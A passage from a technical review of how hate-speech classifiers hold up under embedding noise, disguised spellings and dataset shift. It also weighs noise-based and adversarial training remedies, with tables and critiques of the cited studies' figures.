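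Random spelling damage can look worse than deliberate disguise if there is enough of it. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* reports a test that deleted random characters from 3,000 tweets. The F1 of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier fell from 97.5 to 92.6 with 5% of characters deleted, to 85.5 with 10% and to 76.2 with 15%. At 15%, a five-letter word has only a 44% chance of surviving intact, which makes the test much closer to the first row of the table than to a person disguising one word.

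When the same team also deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of whole words, RoBERTa lost 3.3, 6.2 and 10.4 points. It lost 4.9, 12.0 and 21.3 points when they deleted 5%, 10% and 15% of characters. If words average five letters, those character deletions damage about 23%, 41% and 56% of words. By this rough count, misspelling a word did about as much harm as removing it. Zeroing token vectors may therefore be a reasonable substitute for heavy misspelling, though nobody seems to have tested this on embeddings.

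These results are a limited guide to moderation. The classifier sorts hateful tweets into five kinds, such as religious or age-based, and the data contain no harmless posts, so a mistake means it chose the wrong kind of hate, not that it missed a hateful post. RoBERTa's score on the clean sample was 2.5 points above its cross-validated F1, a gap too large to be chance, so the sample probably included tweets from its training data. Replacing words with slang left the score at exactly 97.52 at all three strengths, most likely because the program found almost nothing to replace. This result is therefore not evidence that the classifier can handle new slang.

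### Evasion that keeps changing

People find new ways to disguise hateful text once filters catch the old ones. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) imitates this by applying nine kinds of change to comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset. Six alter spelling, one uses abbreviations or slang, and two surround the comment with other text. The accuracy of nine existing detectors, averaged over all the kinds of change, was 14% to 36% lower than on ordinary text.

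In the published scores, detectors that do well on comments with extra characters inserted also tend to do well on other spelling changes, but not on changes that add surrounding text. The rank correlation between the nine detectors' ranking on inserted characters and their rankings on the other five spelling changes is between 0.58 and 0.98, while for the two changes that add text it is −0.09 and −0.45. The detector that ranked first on inserted characters ranked last on comments padded with distracting text.

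Many of the scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the lower places in each ranking are partly chance. Even so, a single noise test can't predict how classifiers will rank under all of these changes, because one that ranked them perfectly for misspelling would rank them badly for padding. A tester has to decide which change the noise represents, and may need to disturb the embedding differently for each. For padding, the obvious choice is to mix in the embedding of a harmless post.

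Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned a BERT classifier on one kind of change at a time. Each version did well on the kind it was trained on but often no better than chance on the others. In a further experiment, they trained the classifier on each kind in turn. Plain retraining ended at 78.3% average accuracy. The team's own method uses a language model to suggest what a disguised comment might mean, and it keeps some old examples in the training data. It reached 86.5%, about the same as training on all nine kinds at once. The sequence is simulated, with nine fixed kinds in four orders, so it leaves out people who adapt to the filter. Still, the results suggest that noise fitted to current disguises may poorly represent later ones.

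The simulated changes are harsher than the respellings that Ye and colleagues collected. Kang and colleagues' classifier did better on those respellings after training on 20% to 60% of the simulated data than after training on all of it, which they attribute to the difference in harshness. Similarly, testing with noise as strong as the harshest edits could favour a classifier that is not the best one for milder edits.

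### New topics and new datasets

In the studies above, each changed post has an original version. When hate shifts to a new topic, the new posts have no originals, so a test has to examine how the classifier handles regions of embedding space that contain few of its training posts.

Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, created such regions with real posts. They fine-tuned a model on a hate-speech dataset and grouped its internal vectors for the posts into clusters. They moved neighbouring clusters that lay far from the rest into the test set until it held 10% of the posts, then trained new models on the remaining posts. The training and test sets had the same proportion of hateful posts.

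On 22,317 Reddit comments, four BERT-type models had an F1 of about 82% on hateful posts with a random split. With the cluster split, their F1 was mostly between 0 and 25%. In a second dataset, models trained on the cluster split still performed normally on a separate random sample, so they had learned the task and failed only in the region missing from the training data. Splits made with one model's vectors were also hard for the other three.

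Random noise would probably miss this weakness because it scatters embeddings in all directions. Simple properties of the text didn't consistently explain the failures. On Reddit, the drop was larger when the training set under-represented some categories of hateful keywords. In the second dataset, it also grew as the test posts shared fewer words with the training posts.

Züfle and colleagues warn that their splits probably underestimate real-world performance. A fine-tuned model tends to separate hateful from harmless posts, so a compact region with the normal mix of both is likely to lie near the boundary between them, where posts are ambiguous. The paper's plots show test posts in such a region. In this respect the splits resemble worst-case noise, except that every point is a real post with a human label.

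Testing a classifier on another dataset is less contrived. Cheremetiev and colleagues trained classifiers on the Implicit Hate Corpus and also ran them on DynaHate and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities. The table shows macro-F1 on all three datasets.

| Encoder | Training | Implicit Hate Corpus | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper | Fine-tuned | 81.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
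| NV-Embed | Fine-tuned | 81.2 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| NV-Embed | Frozen | 79.8 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| Stella | Fine-tuned | 79.7 | 63.2 | 80.2 |
| E5 | Fine-tuned | 79.6 | 58.9 | 71.3 |
| Stella | Frozen | 79.2 | 62.3 | 74.6 |
| Jasper | Frozen | 78.3 | 62.1 | 74.9 |
| E5 | Frozen | 72.8 | 62.4 | 67.1 |

The classifier that scored best on in-domain data did not score best on other datasets, where small in-domain differences could become large ones. Fine-tuning NV-Embed barely helped on in-domain data but added 7.0 points on DynaHate and 8.3 on ToxiGen. E5 gained the most from fine-tuning on in-domain data, but its DynaHate score fell by more than three points.

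Still, the ordinary test score predicted fairly well how the eight classifiers would rank on other datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.71 for DynaHate and 0.86 for ToxiGen. A noise test is worth running for this purpose only if it predicts those rankings better. That may be difficult, because the datasets also define their labels differently. The team's version of the Implicit Hate Corpus counts only implicit hate as hateful, whereas DynaHate includes explicit hate as well.

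Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on Jigsaw comments, ran it on DynaHate, and measured how far the text had shifted by comparing the frequencies of short character sequences in the two datasets. The distance was 0.28, just under the 0.30 that would trigger their monitor's alarm. Yet the classifier missed 29% of the hateful posts, and its macro-F1 was 0.53, little better than guessing. The share of all posts that were hateful and missed was 13 percentage points higher than on Jigsaw.

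They also compared earlier and later comments from Civil Comments. The text distance was only 0.08, but the share of identity attacks rose by 3.3 points and the share of missed toxic comments by 1.2. The case with the larger distance also had the larger damage, so distance is not useless, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. The team also chose its own alarm level. For a noise test, the size of a displacement is therefore not enough to predict the harm, even when the tester measures it on real text.

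Recall on DynaHate rose 14 points after the team updated the classifier with 800 DynaHate posts, mostly ones it was likely to get wrong. Much of this gain may come from the threshold, which the team chose using DynaHate posts for the updated model but Jigsaw for the old one. A fair comparison would also reset the old model's threshold using DynaHate, which requires no retraining.

The targeted update's advantage over an update with 800 randomly chosen posts (85% recall against 82%) is also doubtful. Dividing the share of all test posts that were hateful and missed by the miss rate gives the share of test posts that were hateful. This is 55% for the old model and the targeted update but 43% for the random update, although all three were supposedly tested on the same posts.

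### A procedure for testing the forecast

To find out whether noise predicts real change, a tester needs the same classifiers under both. The procedure could go like this:

1. Collect several hundred pairs of original and changed posts for each kind of change. Include harmless posts, and have annotators label both versions. Set aside the pairs whose label changes.
2. Embed both versions with each encoder, exactly as the live system does, and compute δ = z′ − z for every pair.
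3. Measure the length of δ, its angle and its effect on the total, w·δ, separately for hateful and harmless posts.
4. Fit noise to half of the pairs, and keep the other half for testing. No disguised word should appear in both halves.
5. Run at least ten classifiers on the noise and on the held-out real changes, and compare the two rankings.

Earlier papers report similar measurements. *LLMTrace* (2025), a collection for detecting AI-written text, gives the cosine distances between original texts and versions with synonyms swapped in. The tester has to repeat the measurement for each encoder, because encoders differ greatly in how they respond to spelling. In *Data Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, the distance between word vectors correlated with the number of changed letters at 0.77 under a new method and 0.05 under an older one. Giving every encoder noise at the same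 angle would hide this difference, which may be the main reason one classifier handles respelling better than another.

A simple measure of preferred direction is

S = ‖δ̄‖² / average of ‖δ‖²

S is 1 if every edit moves the embedding identically, and about 1/n if n edits move it in random directions. With 500 pairs, chance gives about 0.002. In the example of the post about migrants, where a tenth of the displacement pointed along −w, S is only 0.01, yet the flip rate rose from 1.5% to 73%. Because S can be low even when the flip rate rises sharply, w·δ is the more important measurement.

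Fitting a full covariance matrix is impractical with a few hundred pairs, since at d = 768 it has about 295,000 separate entries. It is easier to add the δ measured on one post to the embedding of another post with the same label and similar length. This keeps the real directions and sizes without assuming a normal distribution. Plain jitter of the same magnitude serves as a control. If the borrowed displacements predict the real ranking and the jitter doesn't, the direction of the displacement accounts for the difference.

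The comparison of rankings should account for clean accuracy. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the detector with the smallest relative loss also had the lowest clean accuracy, about 72%, so it had less to lose. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) corrects for this by fitting a line to ordinary models that uses clean accuracy to predict accuracy under a shift. It then measures how far each of the other models lies above or below that line, which it calls effective robustness, and correlates the values under artificial and natural shifts.

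The number of classifiers matters more than the number of noise draws. Two unrelated rankings of four classifiers agree perfectly one time in 24. With ten classifiers, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the rank correlation exceeds about 0.56. Ten heads on the same encoder provide much less evidence than ten separate encoders. The tester should also repeat the comparison with a kind of change not used in the fitting.

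No published study appears to have made this comparison for hate speech. Sahoo and colleagues simulated encoder updates but did not compare them with a real update, and the studies of disguised text did not measure embedding noise. Much of the material needed already exists. *NoisyHate* has pairs of original and respelled text, DynaHate has edits that change the label, and Cheremetiev and colleagues' eight classifiers have cross-dataset scores. Those classifiers share only four encoders, which is too few to confirm that the noise-based forecast works, though a first comparison could show that it clearly fails.

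## Training a classifier on noisy embeddings

A developer whose classifier fails a noise test can retrain it on disturbed embeddings that keep their original labels. This usually makes the classifier steadier under the disturbance used in training. There is much less evidence that it helps with real changes in hateful text, and some of the published gains came with a large loss of recall. If AUC held up in the test, moving the threshold is a simpler fix because it requires no retraining.

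### Random noise as a weight penalty

Suppose a linear head learns by minimising the squared difference between its total w·z + b and a target y. If the developer adds fresh jitter ε to z at every training step, the average loss for a post is

average of (y − w·(z + ε) − b)² = (y − w·z − b)² + σ²‖w‖²

The cross term disappears because the jitter has mean zero, so training on noisy copies is, on average, the same as ridge regression on the clean embeddings. With 7,000 posts and σ = 0.012, the penalty added to the summed loss is 7,000 × 0.012² × ‖w‖², or about 1.0 × ‖w‖².

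Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that training a neural network with small input noise acts like adding a penalty on the squared gradient of the output with respect to the input. This penalty discourages outputs that change sharply when the input moves slightly. Expanding the loss also gives a term that multiplies the curvature of the output by the remaining error, but this term averages out near the best fit.

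For logistic regression, the noise adds roughly ½σ²‖w‖² × score × (1 − score) to the loss. The last two factors multiply to 0.24 for the post about migrants, which scores 0.60, but only 0.01 for a post that scores 0.99. The noise therefore raises the loss mostly for posts near the decision boundary.

Shrinking all the weights and b in proportion would not reduce the flip rate, which depends only on m/‖w‖. Noise training helps because it shrinks some weights more than others. With squared loss and uncorrelated coordinates, it multiplies the weight on a coordinate with standard deviation s by

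s² / (s² + σ²)

At a displacement angle of 18°, a typical coordinate keeps about 73% of its weight with multilingual-E5-large and 46% with ELECTRA-base, whose embeddings are more crowded. Coordinates that vary less than the typical one lose more weight. The classifier head learns to rely on the directions in which posts differ most. This helps if the other directions held quirks of the dataset. If they held the few signs of implicit hate, the head will pass the next jitter test but miss more implicitly hateful posts.

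When the encoder is frozen and the head is linear, a developer can tune the weight penalty directly instead of training with noise. Noisy training is worthwhile when the head has hidden layers or the noise is added before pooling.

NEFTune, a 2023 method for fine-tuning chatbots, adds random noise to the token embeddings. It draws each coordinate of the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens and d is the number of coordinates per token. The noise over the whole text therefore has a norm of about α/√3 regardless of the text's length, and the noise on each token has a norm of about α/√(3L). A ten-token post gets three times as much noise per token as a ninety-token post, so a developer should tune α on posts of realistic length. NEFTune was designed to improve chatbots' answers, so it may not make a hate-speech classifier more robust.

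### Gaussian noise in detectors of AI-written text

Better evidence on random noise comes from a different classification task, detecting text written by ChatGPT. In *Kill two birds with one stone*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to tell human-written arXiv abstracts from ChatGPT's, then tested it on other kinds of text. They added Gaussian noise to frozen RoBERTa embeddings. The training loss weighted errors on the clean and noisy versions equally, and a small extra term pulled the two versions' representations together. Reinforcement learning adjusted the mean and variance of the noise during training.

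On four test sets from other sources or other text generators, the detector without noise averaged 71% accuracy. Adding plain noise, without the adjustment program, raised the average to 74%, and adding adjusted noise raised it to about 89%. (The paper gives two figures for one of the four sets, and the lower one would make the adjusted-noise average 88%.) On the test set closest to the training data, however, plain noise did better than adjusted noise, 94% against 90%.

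The noise-trained detector also had a higher average AUC than an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa on edited text. It scored 91 against 74 after a program replaced 20% of the words with synonyms, and 69 against 57 after a language model paraphrased the text, though its F1 was lower on the paraphrased text. These results may not carry over to hate speech. Signs of machine authorship are probably spread over a whole text, so noise can blur some of them without removing the rest, whereas a single word may make a post hateful.

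The adjustment program received a higher reward when the detector's training loss was lower, so it searched for noise that kept that loss low, whereas worst-case training searches for noise that raises it.

### An inner search and an outer update

In worst-case training, the developer looks for the model weights θ that minimise

average over posts of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(z + δ), y)

Each training step has two parts. The inner search holds the model fixed and uses one or more gradient steps to find the disturbance δ that raises the loss most. The outer update then holds δ fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss on z + δ, often along with the loss on the clean embedding z.

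For a linear head, the inner search can be solved exactly, and the worst perturbation reduces the post's margin by ε‖w‖. In the running example, ‖w‖ = 15.4 and ε = 0.026, so the margin falls by 0.4. This puts the post about migrants exactly on the boundary during training, and the update has to push it further away.

The distance between the embeddings of hateful and harmless posts limits how large ε can be. If a hateful post and a harmless post are less than 2ε apart, some vector is a noisy copy of both, and no classifier can label it correctly for both. Minimally edited pairs with opposite labels, such as those in DynaHate, are useful for finding this limit. A pair separated by 10° on the unit sphere is 0.17 apart, so ε should stay below 0.087.

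Hate-speech researchers have used this kind of training since at least 2020, when Tran, Hu and colleagues applied it in *HABERTOR* to a small BERT-like detector they had pre-trained on Yahoo comments. Earlier methods used one noise size for all coordinates. *HABERTOR* learns a separate size for each, within fixed limits, and adds a loss term that rewards larger noise. Without such a term, training could lower the loss by shrinking the noise to the minimum allowed.

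The learned noise sizes raised F1 by 0.5 to 1.4 points on tweets and by 0.4 to 0.7 on Wikipedia comments, compared with one hand-tuned size, across five versions of the detector. On the Yahoo data, leaving out the noise training lowered F1 from 66.2 to 65.0. These results are on ordinary comments, so they show that the noise worked as a mild regulariser, but not whether it made the detector more robust.

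*Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* describes a Bengali system trained with gradient-sign noise. The system used ε = 0.1, weighted the clean and noisy losses equally, and applied the noise in every other epoch, which added 10–15% to the training time of those runs. The paper reports ten matched comparisons with and without noise, over two tasks and three encoders. In nine of them, F1 changed by between −1.0 and +1.2 points, little more than chance variation on 10,200 test comments. In the tenth, it rose by 5.2 points to 73.3, but most of that rise probably reflects a poor baseline, because the matching run without noise scored 68.1 while a plain run of the same encoder scored 71.2.

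### When worst-case training stops finding hate

Worst-case training can seriously harm a classifier when hateful posts are rare. In *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues compared several versions under a word-level attack that uses the classifier's internals. The table gives recall on the attacked posts for three datasets. Latent Hatred is another name for the Implicit Hate Corpus.

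| Training | HSOL | Latent Hatred | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49% | 27% | 30% |
| Worst-case, one gradient step | 5% | 10% | 36% |
| Worst-case, several steps | 9% | 13% | 36% |
| Semantic aggregation | 77% | 61% | 38% |

On HSOL, several-step training raised accuracy under attack from 58% to 62%, but recall fell from 49% to 9%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The likely cause is the overlap described above. When noise can move hateful and harmless posts into the same region of the embedding space, a model lowers its average loss by predicting the larger class more often. ToxiGen has about as many toxic statements as harmless ones, which would explain why recall did not collapse there.

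The usual remedy for class imbalance is to give hateful posts more weight in the loss, but Zhang and colleagues argue from a generalisation bound that combining large weights with large noise encourages overfitting. Their method, semantic aggregation, adds a step that pulls the representations of posts in the same class together and pushes the two classes apart, so the classifier can tolerate more noise. Removing this step cut recall under attack from 60% to 19% on Latent Hatred but left it at 36% on ToxiGen.

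Class balance fits the results on ToxiGen and Latent Hatred better than implicit style does. The team links the lack of a gain on ToxiGen to its implicit style, with few common hate words and many negations. That explanation is hard to accept because the gain on Latent Hatred was large, and that dataset is also about implicit hate.

The accuracy, precision and recall published for HSOL imply that 47% of the test posts were hateful in the one-step run and 30% in the semantic-aggregation run, although the test set should have been the same. The fall in recall is too large for this mismatch to explain, but the exact size of each gain is uncertain. Several-step training took 158 minutes on HSOL, compared with 28 for one step and 15 for ordinary training.

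### Three remedies for attacked toxicity classifiers

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* compares three ways of repairing its BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. The simplest needs no retraining and zeroes the two attention heads whose removal most reduces the loss on attacked texts. The second trains the classifier with one-step gradient noise on the token embeddings. The third, data augmentation, trains it on one attacked text for every three clean ones. Each cell gives accuracy on clean text, then on attacked text.

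| Classifier | No remedy | Two heads zeroed | Gradient noise | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 / 0.0 | 94.7 / 66.0 | 95.0 / 42.7 | 88.7 / 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 / 0.0 | 93.9 / 73.1 | 94.9 / 69.0 | 83.6 / 59.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 / 0.2 | 81.4 / 29.1 | 83.2 / 35.0 | 82.9 / 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 / 0.0 | 85.5 / 29.8 | 86.9 / 38.7 | 86.5 / 58.9 |

Zeroing heads worked best on Jigsaw, with almost no loss in clean accuracy, and augmentation worked best on ToxiGen. According to the paper, the Jigsaw classifiers pass most of their evidence through a single head, which the attack exploits, so removing that head blocks the attack. The ToxiGen classifiers spread the work over many heads, and augmentation can teach them the attacked patterns without damaging any one crucial path.

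Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments that the team attacked were toxic, which makes the Jigsaw half of this result look much weaker. The attack succeeded on 5,026 comments for BERT and 2,415 for RoBERTa, so at least 88% and 76% of the successes, respectively, were harmless comments that the classifier flagged after the attack. A useless classifier that never flags anything would get all of those right. If the comparison used a representative sample of the successful attacks, that classifier would beat every remedy in the two Jigsaw rows.

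Zeroing the heads seems to move the classifier in that direction. When the team varied the share of toxic comments in a clean test set, the accuracy loss for RoBERTa on Jigsaw rose from 1.7 points at 10% toxic to 36.9 points at 90%. These figures imply that recall fell by about 41 points and the false-alarm rate by about 3. The measured loss in clean accuracy was only half a point because 92% of the comments in that test were harmless.

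Augmentation had the opposite problem on Jigsaw. A classifier that flags nothing would score 92.1% on the clean comments, and both augmented classifiers scored lower. RoBERTa scored 83.6%, so it must have flagged at least 9% of the harmless comments. The ToxiGen results are more informative, at least for RoBERTa, because about 45% of its attacked texts were toxic. There, augmentation was clearly the best of the three remedies and did not reduce clean accuracy. The best remedy therefore differed by dataset, but the mix of toxic and harmless texts may account for much of the difference that the paper attributes to attention heads.

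### Masking suspicious words and removing shared directions

Two recent defences change what reaches the classifier. Their published tests use film reviews, news and similar texts, with no hate speech.

In *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) insert mask tokens in front of each training text so that the model learns to handle them. When classifying new texts, they replace up to 20% of the tokens with the mask token, choosing those that are rare in the training data, because attack programs tend to replace common words with rare ones. On short film reviews, average accuracy under four attack programs rose from 13% to 69%, and accuracy on unattacked reviews stayed at about 92%.

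Rarity is a risky signal for hate speech because slurs, coded terms and new coinages are rare too. Masking a disguised slur removes the insult along with the disguise. Even in the film reviews, 36% of the tokens masked under one attack were words that the attack had not changed. A developer who tries this method should first check recall on clean posts that contain rare hateful terms.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, note that the token vectors of a text often share one dominant direction. They compute this direction separately for each text, subtract it from every token vector in the last layer and pool the resulting vectors. They apply this step while fine-tuning the encoder. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy under a synonym-swapping attack rose from 6% to 30%, compared with 13% for several-step worst-case training. Accuracy on unaltered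 text fell from 92.1% to 90.9% on film reviews and by 3.5 points on customer reviews.

The effect was much smaller for Qwen2.5, a newer model built to generate text. Removing one direction raised its accuracy under the same attack from 6% to 9%, and removing three raised it to 13%. Many current hate-speech classifiers use embeddings from models of this kind, so the BERT figures are probably too optimistic for them.

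### Training and testing on the same noise

A classifier trained on jitter will normally do well on a jitter test, because the training minimised almost the same quantity that the test measures. A good score then shows that the training worked, but it is no longer independent evidence about new text. This is true even if the test uses new posts and new random draws, because the kind of noise is the same.

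The gain from a defence can shrink under a different disturbance, as it did for semantic aggregation. Its recall on attacked HSOL posts was 77% in the comparison above, but Zhang and colleagues report 53% under TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms, and 36% under HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose its edits. fBERT, a detector without this defence, did better on both attacks, at 57% and 47%, so a developer who saw only the first attack would have picked the wrong detector for the other two.

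In the HotFlip experiments and the tests by Kang and colleagues, training on embedding noise protected less against real character edits than training on the edits themselves, and training on one kind of disguise often failed to help with others.

Gains may also disappear after one more epoch of training. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, the BERT classifier for Jigsaw reached 42.7% accuracy on attacked texts after three epochs of gradient-noise training, then dropped to 10.9% after the fourth. RoBERTa fell from 69.0% to 12.4% between the first epoch and the second. Accuracy on clean texts stayed within about 1.5 points throughout, so testing only on clean texts would have missed these drops. The ToxiGen classifiers were stable. The comparison of remedies uses each classifier's best epoch on attacked text, which overstates how well this method works on Jigsaw.

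That study also seems to have reused attacks made against the original classifiers. A repaired classifier can do well on old attacks because its weak points have moved, and a new search might find the new ones just as easily.

A developer can avoid most of these traps with a stricter comparison:

1. Train on one kind of disturbance and test on others. Masking and jitter have nearly the same effect on many linear heads, so the held-out tests should include real respellings or other edited posts.
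2. Choose the noise strength and the stopping epoch on validation posts, and keep ε below half the distance between minimally edited pairs with different labels.
3. Compare the result with two cheap alternatives, the old classifier with a new threshold and a new head with a stronger weight penalty.
4. Run any worst-case search again on the finished classifier.
5. Compare recall at the same false-alarm rate, with separate figures for explicit and implicit hate. Check too that the classifier still changes its answer when an edit changes the correct label.
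6. Repeat the tests after every later round of training.

If the classifier passes the held-out noise tests but still fails on real posts, training with more noise is unlikely to help. Training on recent labelled posts, like those Xin and colleagues used for their update, would probably help more.
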